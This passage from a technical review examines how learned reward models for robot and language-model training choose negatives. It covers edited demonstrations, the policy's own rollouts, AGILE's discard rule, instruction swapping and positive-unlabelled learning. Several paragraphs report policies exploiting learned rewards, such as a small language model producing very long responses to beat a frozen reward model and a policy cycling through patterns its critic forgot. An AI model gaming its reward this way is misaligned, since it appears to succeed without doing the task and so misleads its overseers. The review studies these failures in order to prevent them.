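One cut-off cannot fit every recording, though. Liang and colleagues placed it where 90% of the sampled recordings had finished, so in most recordings the task ends somewhat earlier and a few frames after completion still have targets below 1. To reduce the effect of these errors, they excluded frames with nearly complete progress from the success-detection loss. When a source's end points varied too much, they used that source only for comparisons.

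A clip that ends after the task is complete can be mislabeled as a failure. ReWiND's imitations of near-success are particularly prone to this error because the last three of 16 frames cover almost a fifth of a video. *Event2Reward* sets a completion boundary for each recording and excludes everything after it. Demo2Reward labels each clip from its frames, so a clip that ends after completion counts as a success.

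### Tasks that look the same backward

A reversed video of a robot stirring a pot still shows a robot stirring a pot. If the spoon ends where it began, the first and last images are nearly identical, and swapping them produces a negative that is nearly identical to the positive. A yes-or-no classifier can then do no better than output 0.5 for both. In a progress model, the target falls during the rewound part even though the robot is still stirring the pot. Wiping and shaking have the same problem.

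Repeated motion is difficult for progress models in any case, because the same image appears at several stages of the task. To encourage Robometer to track repetition, Liang and colleagues included 83 recordings with instructions such as "stir 3 times" in a collection of about a million. In their test of failure detection on seven tasks, stirring a pot was the only task on which Robometer did worse than RoboReward, which uses clipping but not reversal. With about 14 attempts per task, the difference may well be due to chance.

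### Elapsed time is not achievement

Even when a recording starts and stops at the right moments, the target $t/T$ assumes that the robot makes the same progress in every frame. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, describe a robot that smooths a garment, loses its grip and wrinkles it again before finishing. The target keeps rising through the slip. Over any stretch of $H$ frames, it changes by

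$$\frac{t+H}{T}-\frac{t}{T}=\frac{H}{T},$$

whatever happens in them. A method that rates actions by the progress that follows them would rate the slip as highly as a good fold. The rating also depends on the operator's speed, because ten frames are worth 0.10 in a recording of 100 frames and 0.05 in one of 200.

Rewinding carries the same error over in reverse. When the video plays backward through the slip, the wrinkles disappear while the target falls.

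Zhao and colleagues correct the targets by comparing recordings. For each frame, they find the most similar frame in each of the other recordings, discard poor matches, and average the time labels of the rest. If a wrinkled garment appears at 0.60 in one recording but similar garments appear at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 in others, the corrected value is 0.45. In 150 real recordings of cloth folding, 13.4% of frames were followed by a drop in corrected progress over about 1.7 seconds. The true figure could differ, since nobody had measured actual progress. The method also can't correct a delay that all the recordings share, so if every operator pauses before the last fold, the pause still counts as progress.

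### Failures that no edit can produce

Every frame of an edited recording comes from a success, so none shows the ball on the floor or a cup the arm has knocked over. *DenseReward* (2026) criticizes methods that build negatives from successful demonstrations for this reason, and Thiruvenkadam and colleagues likewise argue that such edits do not cover the failures robots plausibly make. The loss therefore does not constrain the scores for these cases.

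A reversed success also looks little like a real accident. A dropped ball falls and may roll away, but in the reversed recording the ball rises out of the box into the gripper and travels back along the operator's path. In a reversed pour, the liquid moves upward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically impossible, but argue that they should do no harm because a policy will never produce them. This argument addresses only the scores of the impossible sequences themselves. A model could still learn to lower its score only when the motion looks impossible, which would help it little in judging real failures. The better rankings of real attempts by ReWiND and Robometer suggest that this is not the main thing they learned.

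The missing cases matter because they are common. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most losses of progress come at the end of a failed attempt or after a drop. Tian and colleagues want more synthetic failures to complement real ones. The survey also reports that vision-language models detect drops far more often than misplaced objects, and cutting or rewinding a recording of a ball landing in the red box cannot produce one where it lands in the blue box.

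## The policy's own attempts as negatives

A half-trained policy told to put the ball in the red box will eventually put it in the blue one. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of such attempts anyway, so using them as negatives requires no extra data collection. Each rollout also comes with the instruction that the policy received, and the scene usually contains the right objects. A reward model therefore usually can't reject the rollout just by noticing that the first frame has no red box, as it can with many instruction swaps.

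Rollouts also show the behaviour that the reward model will have to score next, including behaviour that exploits its mistakes.

### Fixed and changing negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared negatives drawn from the policy as it trained with a fixed set collected from a random policy. The tasks had no instructions, only examples of states in which the goal had been reached. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal. Its average final distance was 2.7 or 3.9 with fixed negatives, depending on the objective, and about 0.6 under both objectives with negatives from the policy in training. For a robot arm pushing a cylinder to a target, the distance was 0.25 with fixed negatives and about 0.1 with the policy's own. The choice of negatives may not explain the whole difference, because the method that used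 the policy's own negatives also built the policy's action probabilities into the classifier. But the results fit the concern of Fu, Singh and colleagues that a policy can learn to exploit a classifier trained on fixed negatives.

Reward models for text show the same problem. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to imitate a larger one. Their reward model takes a prompt and a response, and is trained to score the large model's responses above the small model's. When they froze the reward model before reinforcement learning, the small model was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when they kept training the reward model on fresh responses.

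*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports that a frozen reward model's AUC on held-out data fell to 0.076 as the policy changed. This means the model scored a demonstration above a policy response in fewer than 8% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With a policy that had first learned to imitate the demonstrations, refitting the reward on recent responses raised the final result against a standard instruction-tuned model from 58.1% to 85.8%.

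A reward model trained only on the latest rollouts can also forget older failures. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains a language model against a learned critic, suggests that the policy exploited this by cycling through patterns the critic had forgotten. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by filling half of each reward-training batch with comparisons from earlier in training, without changing the batch size. The policy still learns only from its fresh responses. This improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over fresh negatives alone, and the reward model's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times.

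### How AGILE trains its reward

The reward model of Bahdanau and colleagues is part of AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), which trains the policy and the reward model together. The policy acts in GridLU, a 5×5 grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. It can walk around, pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. The main task has 990 possible instructions, such as one to put a red circle directly above a blue square.

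Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts for 30 steps.
2. The system stores every state from the attempt in a buffer, together with the instruction. The buffer holds 100,000 of these pairs, or about 3,300 attempts.
3. The reward model trains on a batch of 256 pairs. Half are positives from a fixed set of instructions and matching goal states, and half are negatives from the buffer.
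4. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each step at which the reward model's output $D$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

In practice these steps run in parallel, with 15 processes training the policy and one training the reward model. Each positive is only a single picture of a finished task, but the system needs many of them. The policy reached about 60% success with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 to reach its best performance.

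Because every step in a goal state earns a reward, the best policy reaches one quickly and stays there. Most of the states it adds to the buffer are therefore goal states, and training treats them all as negatives.

### How success turns into a low score

In the two-box example, a success had an ideal score of $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ was the policy's success rate. For AGILE, $s$ is the share of buffer states that fulfil their instruction. This score stays above the one-half cut-off until the policy is perfect, but only if the policy's successes are spread over the possible goal states exactly as the examples are.

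Policies rarely spread their successes this way. Suppose an instruction has $m$ valid arrangements, equally common in the examples, and one of them makes up a share $f$ of the policy's states. That arrangement's ideal score is

$$D^*=\frac{1/m}{1/m+f}=\frac{1}{1+mf}.$$

If the examples cover ten arrangements and the policy reaches one of them 60% of the time, that arrangement scores $0.1/0.7=0.14$ and earns no reward, even though it is correct. The other nine, which the policy never builds, have an ideal score of 1. Training therefore pushes the policy to abandon a working solution and learn another, which will also lose its reward once it makes up more than 10% of the buffer. To keep the reward, the policy has to spread its attempts across all ten arrangements, although any one of them would satisfy the instruction.

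Some tasks allow more than ten arrangements. In a second GridLU task, the policy has to build shapes from four blocks, and a square alone fits into the grid in 16 positions. If 60% of the buffer shows the square in the same position, the ideal score for that position is $1/(1+9.6)=0.09$.

The penalty can also depend on details irrelevant to the task. After dropping the last block of a shape, the agent is standing on that block. Bahdanau and colleagues count all 25 agent positions as valid. If the positive examples use these positions equally often, the agent stands on one of the shape's four blocks in 16% of them. If 60% of the buffer shows a finished shape with the agent still on a block, those states have an ideal score of $0.16/(0.16+0.6)=0.21$, and the policy can regain its reward by stepping off the block.

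The worst case is a cue that separates all the examples from all the rollouts. Xu and Denil (2019) mention lighting as a possible cue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. If it differs between the examples and the rollouts, an ideal classifier scores every rollout 0, even the successful ones, and the policy has nothing to learn from. For text, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all policy answers as negative trains the reward to detect writing style instead of good reasoning. GridLU avoids the most obvious cues of this kind because the same program draws the examples and the rollouts.

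### Discarding the highest-scored states

Bahdanau and colleagues deal with false negatives by using the reward model to guess which states are successes. They rank the buffer states by $D$, discard the top $1-\rho$ as possible successes, and train on the rest, where $\rho$ is the anticipated negative rate. At $\rho=25\%$, the reward model trains on the lowest-scored quarter of the states.

If every success ranks above every failure and the discarded part is large enough to include all the successes, no false negatives remain. The ideal score for a correct arrangement is then 1 and no longer depends on how often the policy builds it or where the agent stands.

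The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. For a batch of size $BS$, it draws

$$\frac{BS}{2(1-\rho)}$$

states from the buffer, rejects the top $1-\rho$ of them, and states that $BS/2$ remain. With $BS=256$ and $\rho=0.25$, it would draw 171 states and keep about 43, not 128. The two numbers agree only at $\rho=50\%$, and at $\rho=100\%$ the formula divides by zero. Drawing $BS/(2\rho)$ states would give the intended result, since a quarter of 512 is 128. The formula would also be right if $\rho$ meant the share to discard, so the likeliest explanation is a slip in notation.

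If the experiments used the printed formula, they had only one negative for every three positives, and an ideal classifier would reward a state until it was three times as common in the rollouts as in the examples. That would protect more successes, but it would also make the model more likely to reward failures that resemble the examples. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the results.

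### Results in GridLU

The best setting on the main task was $\rho=25\%$. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, averaged over five runs, and the reward model's agreement with the true reward also peaked at 99.5%. With larger values of $\rho$, both learned faster at the start, but the policy started getting worse after 100 to 200 million steps of a 500-million-step run. In preliminary experiments without discarding, the reward model failed to learn a correct reward.

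A value as low as 25% makes sense if we count states instead of attempts. A policy that finishes a task in seven or eight steps and then stays put spends about three quarters of a 30-step episode in goal states, which matches the share of the buffer that $\rho=25\%$ discards. This is only a guess, because Bahdanau and colleagues don't report how long successful attempts took. Still, the right value must depend on the length of the episodes and on how quickly and how often the policy succeeds.

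Missed successes stayed below 3% of rewards throughout training. If this is a share of all rewards, it is weak evidence that the model recognized most successes early on. When only 5% of states are successes, a model could miss half of them and the figure would be 2.5%.

Bahdanau and colleagues report a growing number of false positives when $\rho$ was not small enough, whereas the derivation predicts that false negatives will cause missed successes. The reward model may have relied on incidental details because it could not separate the policy's successes from the examples by the task itself. Some failures would share these details with the examples and so score above one half. The measurements may also understate the missed successes, because a policy tends to stop producing solutions that receive no reward, and few would remain in the states on which the reward model was checked.

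False positives were common during the first 20 million steps, at 20% to 50% depending on $\rho$. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors helped by acting as a curriculum. Rewards were easy to earn at first and became harder as the reward model improved, whereas the true reward gave the policy nothing until it reached a perfect goal state. In support of this, the same algorithm learned faster with AGILE than with the true reward. But when they also trained the true-reward policy to predict rewards, it learned about as fast as AGILE and reached 99.9% success.

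Fu, Singh and colleagues also found that their learned reward beat a true yes-or-no reward on the four-legged robot and the pushing task. These results are compatible with the evidence that false positives are especially harmful, because that evidence came mostly from random errors that continued throughout training, while AGILE's early errors were temporary and probably fell mostly on states that were nearly right. Nobody has tested the curriculum explanation directly, for example by adding early false positives to the true reward.

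A reward trained on one policy's rollouts can remain useful when the behaviour has to change. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training, which cut success on instructions about red squares from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and used it to continue training the policy, and success rose to 69.3%.

The shape-building task was a harder test because each instruction had millions of valid goal states. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no true reward for it and judged 200 final states from the best of ten training runs by eye. The policy built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of episodes with eight, half of which were distractors. It usually worked toward the right shape and got stuck on the other blocks, so the failures may have come more from the policy than from the reward.

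### What the rule throws away

The discard rule uses the reward model's scores to correct the reward model's training data, so it works only where the scores are already roughly right. Suppose a robot's buffer contains 100 states. Five show the ball hanging over the red box and score 0.95, ten show the ball in the red box and score 0.90, and the other 85 are ordinary failures with lower scores. At $\rho=25\%$, the rule discards the five hanging-ball states, the ten successes and 60 of the ordinary failures, so the reward model trains on the 25 states it already scores lowest.

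The hanging balls were the most valuable negatives in the buffer because each would have had a gradient of 0.95, compared with perhaps 0.02 for a ball lying on the table. The rule discards them, which removes much of the protection against exploitation that was the reason for using rollouts.

Some protection remains. If the policy hangs the ball over the box in 90% of its states, the rule can't discard them all, and at least 15% of the buffer will be hanging-ball states that count as negatives. The ideal score for those states then falls to 0, because no example shows a hanging ball. But if the policy spends 75% of its time or less on an exploit, the rule may discard all of those states.

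Despite this, the reward model still reached 99.5% accuracy in GridLU, so most of the early false positives must have disappeared. The model had probably learned enough from the remaining negatives to reject the failures that the rule discarded. Bahdanau and colleagues also found it crucial to limit the size of the reward network's weights, which may have kept its wrong predictions from becoming too confident. The grid is small and its pictures are simple, so a reward model given images of a real robot may not correct its errors as easily.

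The rule can also preserve the opposite error. If a correct arrangement already has a score of 0.14, it ranks too low to be discarded and continues to serve as a negative. The rule therefore keeps a success out of the negatives only if the reward model scores it highly. It is most likely to work when the reward model learns to identify success while the policy still rarely succeeds.

Even a perfect ranking leaves the problem of choosing $\rho$. If every success ranks above every failure, the share of false negatives among the states that the rule keeps is

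$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; s-(1-\rho)\big)}{\rho}.$$

The table shows this share, followed by the share of all true failures that the rule discards.

| $\rho$ | 10% of states are successes | 50% are successes | 90% are successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% false, 0% discarded | 50% false, 0% discarded | 90% false, 0% discarded |
| 75% | 0% false, 17% discarded | 33% false, 0% discarded | 87% false, 0% discarded |
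| 50% | 0% false, 44% discarded | 0% false, 0% discarded | 80% false, 0% discarded |
| 25% | 0% false, 72% discarded | 0% false, 50% discarded | 60% false, 0% discarded |

Each $\rho$ below 100% is exactly right only when the success share $s$ equals $1-\rho$. If $s is lower, the rule discards real failures, starting with the ones that look most like successes, and if $s$ is higher, some successes remain as false negatives. This matches the GridLU curves, in which policies trained with larger values of $\rho$ learned faster at first and deteriorated later.

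Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning $\rho$ for each task and keep it fixed during training. Lowering it as the policy improves would be better in principle, but this requires estimating the share of states that are successes, which is hard when the reward model is the only means of identifying them. Positive-unlabelled learning, which Xu and Denil propose as an alternative, requires the same estimate.

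The rule also ranks states from all instructions together. This helps when the policy has mastered only some instructions, since most of the discarded states will come from those. But if the reward model scores every state too high under one instruction, the policy's failures on that instruction will be among the first states discarded.

An experiment with a related method suggests that relying on the reward model's own scores hurts performance. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a method that ends an attempt early once those scores indicate that it is going well, so that fewer successful states become negatives. On three tasks in which a robot arm lifted, boxed or stacked cubes, the method worked clearly better when it used the true reward to determine when to stop. These tasks had no instructions and the method doesn't rank states, so the result is only indirect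 evidence about AGILE.

### Use since 2018

Later systems have kept AGILE's use of rollouts, but few seem to have used its discard rule directly. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) trained an agent in a simulated 3D playroom, where people had given each other instructions such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed". Its reward model used short sequences from the human recordings as positives and sequences from the agent as negatives, and the published method has no discard step.

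To keep the reward model from memorising the human recordings, the researchers randomly cropped, rotated and distorted its images. They also trained it to predict whether the images and the instruction came from the same episode, which is a form of instruction swap. The finished model's rewards depended on the instruction. The same recording received much less reward when the researchers changed the robot's colour in the instruction to one not in the room.

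Human judges rated the agent successful in 37% of episodes when it learned only by imitation, 47% when it also learned from the reward, and 57% when half of the training episodes also replayed instructions recorded from people. On the simpler task of putting a named object on a bed, the reward alone failed to train an agent. The agent's success rates were moderate, so it may have produced too few false negatives to cause serious trouble. Imitation also gave it a source of training that didn't depend on the reward. The researchers noticed that when the reward model gave low scores to human recordings outside its training set, the agent was likely to perform poorly, as we would expect if the reward model had memorised its positives.

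*PROGRESSOR* (2024) applies the same idea to progress rewards for robots. While the policy trains, the reward model learns to assign less progress to the policy's rollouts than to expert recordings. Continued training on the expert recordings keeps the estimates from drifting too far. The method assumes the rollouts are inferior, which is safe at the start of training but becomes less accurate as the policy improves.

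Some methods for language models avoid labelling every attempt as a negative. The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* compares the policy's answer with an expert's and can label the two a tie. After about 150 training steps it did so for around 70% of answers, and removing the option lowered the final policy's score from 41.3% to 38.6%. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes further and labels policy answers that agree with the expert's as positives. Both methods compare the attempt with an expert's answer to the same question. AGILE has no such reference for a particular attempt, so it relies on the score alone.

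Żołna and colleagues came closest to testing the discard rule, which they describe as a heuristic solution to false negatives in a very similar setting. They did not run it, but their experiments included a version that removed successful rollouts using the true reward. The GridLU comparison of different values of $\rho$ therefore remains the main evidence for the discard rule, and we don't know how close the rule comes to perfect filtering.

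## How much false negatives cost, and remedies other than discarding

A simulator can filter rollouts perfectly because it has access to which ones succeeded. Żołna and colleagues used this to measure how much false negatives harm learning. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard method that trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from policy rollouts and turns its output into the policy's reward. In their diagnostic version, Oracle Filtering, the simulator removes every successful rollout from the negatives. The policy never receives the true reward, so any improvement must come from the change in the classifier's training set.

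They used three BabyAI tasks. In GoToLocal, the agent goes to a named object, such as the yellow key. In PickupLoc, the instruction also gives the object's position relative to the agent's starting point. In PutNextLocal, the agent puts one object next to another. A policy that copied the demonstrated actions needed 125,000, 354,000 and 250,000 demonstrations respectively to exceed 99% success. The table gives success rates in percent with 1/64 (about 2,000 to 5,500), 1/8 and all of those demonstrations.

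| Task and share of demonstrations | Copying the demonstrated actions | All rollouts as negatives | Oracle Filtering | Agent Fake Conditioning with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal, all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
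| PickupLoc, all | 100 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal, all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Filtering added 38 to 47 points with the smallest sets, but only 1 to 2.5 points with the full sets. The density ratio alone doesn't explain such a large loss from false negatives. The policy's reward here is $-\log(1-D)$. With an ideal classifier, a success would earn 0.75 when the policy succeeds 90% of the time and 0.69 when it always succeeds, while a failure would earn 0. A policy could still learn from that difference. But a classifier with only 2,000 demonstrations can memorise them and score every rollout near 0, including the successes. Memorising gets harder with more demonstrations, which fits the pattern in the table.

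Filtering also gives the remaining negatives more weight. The loss averages over them, so when 90% of rollouts succeed, each failure counts ten times as much as it did before. Some of the improvement may come from this extra weight. Training also stopped once a policy had passed ten evaluations at 99%, so we don't know whether the successful policies would have stayed successful.

The PutNextLocal figures for filtering are less certain than the others. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (2020), a shorter version of the study by Żołna and colleagues, reports 84.2% with the smallest set of demonstrations and 99.0% with an eighth of the demonstrations, while the full paper reports 66.7% and 93.1%. The full paper's text still states that filtering solves every task with an eighth of the demonstrations, but its table contradicts this.

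False negatives also matter when there is only one instruction. On the task of going to a red ball, the success rate with the smallest set was 78.5% when all rollouts were used as negatives and 99.7% when they were filtered.

### Giving a successful rollout another instruction

Outside a simulator, Oracle Filtering requires checking every attempt. Żołna and colleagues' practical alternative, Fake Conditioning, keeps the trajectory but replaces its instruction. If the policy puts the ball in the red box as instructed, the classifier's negative example pairs that trajectory with "open the drawer", which the trajectory doesn't accomplish. The policy still acts on the original instruction, and the false one appears only in the classifier's training data.

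In Agent Fake Conditioning the swapped trajectories are policy rollouts. With $S$ as the set of known instructions, the loss is

$$L_{A}=\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{agent}},\;\tilde c\sim S\setminus\{c\}}\big[-\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log D(c,\tau)\big].$$

Expert Fake Conditioning swaps the instructions of demonstrations instead:

$$L_{E}=\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}},\;\tilde c\sim S\setminus\{c\}}\big[-\log(1-D(\tilde c,\tau))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log D(c,\tau)\big].$$

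Both leave some false negatives when instructions overlap, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge for their own swaps. Agent Fake Conditioning can also produce false negatives when the policy fails at one instruction but fulfils another. If the policy puts the ball in the blue box by mistake, the random replacement might be "put the ball in the blue box". Suppose there are 20 equally common instructions that don't overlap, and half of all rollouts fulfil a random wrong one. The replacement then matches what the policy did with probability $0.5/19$, or 2.6%, and the ideal score for a success is $1/(1+0.026)=0.97$. As the policy improves, these mistakes become rarer and the score rises toward 1, whereas with unaltered rollouts it falls.

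In Agent Fake Conditioning, every positive is a demonstration and every negative is a rollout, so the classifier can still separate them by a cue such as lighting, without using the instruction. Oracle Filtering has the same weakness. Expert Fake Conditioning avoids this because each demonstration appears both with its own instruction and with false ones. But its classifier never trains on the policy's behaviour, so the policy may find behaviour that the classifier scores too highly.

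Swapping instructions also removes a useful kind of negative, a rollout paired with the instruction it nearly fulfils. Suppose the policy is told to put the ball in the red box, but holds the ball over the box and never lets go. Agent Fake Conditioning pairs that rollout with "open the drawer" or "put the ball in the blue box", but not with the red-box instruction. The red-box pair matters most, but it becomes a negative only if the policy makes the same mistake under some other instruction.

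### Two extra classifiers

Żołna and colleagues therefore tested two auxiliary classifiers. The Done Detector takes finished demonstrations as positives and all their unfinished beginnings, $B^{\text{sub}}_{\text{expert}}$, as negatives, always with the original instruction:

$$L_{D}=\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B^{\text{sub}}_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log(1-D(c,\tau))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log D(c,\tau)\big].$$

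This is clipping, so it covers the ball that hangs over the right box. Recognising the named object isn't enough to separate the two groups.

Blank Conditioning separates rollouts from demonstrations as the plain method does, but replaces every instruction with the same blank, $c_\emptyset$:

$$L_{B}=\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{agent}}}\big[-\log(1-D(c_\emptyset,\tau))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log D(c_\emptyset,\tau)\big].$$

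It is meant to keep the policy's behaviour close to the demonstrations, where a classifier trained with Expert Fake Conditioning is reliable. But it brings back the false negatives. Without an instruction, a ball in the blue box looks like a demonstration even when the policy was supposed to use the red one, so competent failures resemble positives too.

The ablation table compares the combinations. The first three columns of results use 1/64 of the demonstrations, and the last uses all of them.

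| Negatives | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal | PutNextLocal, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered rollouts | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
| Agent Fake Conditioning | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
| – with Done Detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| – with Blank Conditioning | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 99.5 |
| – with both | 94.6 | 96.8 | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | 89.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 | 53.1 |
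| – with Done Detector | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 99.6 |
| – with Blank Conditioning | 94.5 | 88.9 | 37.6 | 78.5 |
| – with both | 99.3 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 98.1 |
| Agent and Expert together, with Done Detector | 98.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 99.8 |

Swapping the rollouts' instructions accounts for most of the gain. On PutNextLocal, it raised success from 26.9% to 91.4%, more than Oracle Filtering achieved. Variety may explain this, since each rollout can serve as a negative with many instructions, while a failure kept by filtering is paired only with its original one. The Done Detector added 7 to 9 points to Agent Fake Conditioning with the smallest sets.

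The Done Detector made the most difference in the case described earlier, Expert Fake Conditioning on PutNextLocal with all the data. The 53.1% figure is an average over three runs, so one or two collapsed runs could explain much of why it is so low. But the risk of collapse is itself a problem, and this classifier also scored below the plain method on PickupLoc with all the data (94.6% against 98.2%).

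Blank Conditioning improved Expert Fake Conditioning on GoToLocal and PickupLoc, where the classifier lacked training data from the policy, but lowered its PutNextLocal score from 91.0% to 37.6%. It lowered all three scores for Agent Fake Conditioning, which already uses rollouts and so had less to gain. Żołna and colleagues also suspect that false negatives lowered the scores.

A further experiment shows that the label on an unfinished demonstration matters. Adding partial trajectories to the plain method, with partial demonstrations as positives and partial rollouts as negatives, lowered success with all the data from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. Performance improved with the Done Detector, which uses the same partial demonstrations as negatives.

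All these results depend on a "Done" action that lets the agent end its attempt. With an eighth of the demonstrations, removing this action reduced the success rate of Agent Fake Conditioning with the Done Detector from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal. Żołna and colleagues add the same action to the end of every demonstration. If the unfinished versions lack it, the Done Detector could distinguish them from the full demonstrations by the last action alone. The improvement in the ablation suggests that the detector learned more than this shortcut, but a robot dataset with a similar end marker would need to be checked for it.

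Fake Conditioning can't run on a dataset with only one instruction, so Żołna and colleagues trained on all of GoToLocal and then tested on the red-ball task. Few demonstrations in the smallest set involved a red ball, but the policy trained on it reached 98.9%, close to the 99.7% of Oracle Filtering.

### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's method, positive-unlabelled reward learning, treats rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures instead of labelling them all negative. It estimates the loss on the failures without identifying which rollouts failed.

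Let $\eta$ be the share of successes among the rollouts. With labels, the classifier would minimise

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log D]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Demonstrations can stand in for the successes in the first term. For the second term we have no labelled failures, but the average over all rollouts is $\eta$ times the average over successes plus $1-\eta$ times the average over failures. Subtracting the successes' part gives

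$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollout}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Suppose 30% of rollouts succeed, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for every success and 0.1 for every failure. The penalty for treating a rollout as a negative is 2.30 for a success and 0.11 for a failure, so the average over all rollouts is $0.3\times2.30+0.7\times0.11=0.76$. Subtracting the successes' share, $0.3\times2.30=0.69$, leaves the failures' share, 0.07. If we wrongly assume that 10% succeed, we subtract only 0.23, and the remaining 0.53 consists mostly of penalties on successes. If we assume that 50% succeed, we subtract 1.15 and get −0.39, which is impossible because penalties can't sum to a negative number.

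A flexible network can produce such negative values even when the share is right. By pushing its scores for the training demonstrations toward 1, it makes the subtracted term as large as it likes. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, saw this on handwritten digits, where the estimated loss on the training data went below zero while the loss on test data rose. Their correction, which Xu and Denil adopt, stops the estimate at zero:

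$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D]+\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollout}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big).$$

In practice the algorithm allows a small tolerance below zero, and takes a step in the opposite direction when a batch exceeds it.

### Why the assumed share matters

The true share $s$ changes as the policy learns, but Xu and Denil keep $\eta$ fixed. If successful rollouts look like the demonstrations, the loss on a success with output $D$ is

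$$-\eta\log D-(s-\eta)\log(1-D),$$

provided that $\eta$ is no larger than $s$. The ideal score is then $\eta/s$, which reaches 1 only when the assumed share is right. If $\eta$ is larger than $s$, successes can score 1, but the loss no longer forces failures to score low. The table gives the ideal score of a success for the three values that Xu and Denil used, with the plain method for comparison.

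| Assumed share $\eta$ | 10% of rollouts succeed | 50% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, failures open | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1, failures open | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 1, failures open | 1, failures open | 0.78 |
| Plain method | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

"Open" means that failures can score high without penalty. If $\eta=0.5$ and the demonstrations score 0.9, the limit at zero lets every rollout score as high as 0.68, even if all of them failed. A fixed share therefore risks false positives early in training and missed successes late. At 90% success, an assumed share of 0.5 is hardly better than the plain method, and 0.25 is worse.

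Xu and Denil observed both errors in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a toy banana. With a low $\eta$, the classifier tended to label everything a failure, and with a high $\eta$ it labelled everything a success. The classifier separated held-out demonstrations from failures best at $\eta = 0.5$, which also produced the best policy. They chose 0.25 for a walking robot and 0.7 for stacking blocks, so one value did not suit every task.

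With suitable values, the method nearly matched the expert on lifting and clearly beat the plain method on stacking, though it didn't reach the best possible performance there. Both methods used image distortions to discourage memorising. All methods did about equally well on the easier walking task. These tasks had no instructions, and the experiments used 50 to 200 demonstrations each.

The lifting results also show the memorising directly. As the plain method's policy improved, its classifier still accepted the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones. The positive-unlabelled classifier accepted all the demonstrations in both sets. Preventing memorisation may matter more than correcting the density ratio, since the ideal scores for $\eta=0.5$ and the plain method are so close at high success rates.

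Xu and Denil also report that the share of rollout states the classifier accepted rose to about the assumed 0.5 by the end of training. They take this as a sign that the estimate was right. It could be, because the rollout buffer keeps older failures, but the agreement is weak evidence because the loss pushes the classifier toward accepting that share. "Success" is also loosely defined, since the classifier scores single images and treats every image from a demonstration as a positive, including those from before the arm has touched anything.

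The positive-unlabelled loss allows some rollouts to score highly, but which ones do depends on the network's architecture and training. Xu and Denil tested this by changing the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the policy's training, so that a classifier could tell the two apart by those objects alone. The positive-unlabelled method still did better than the plain one.

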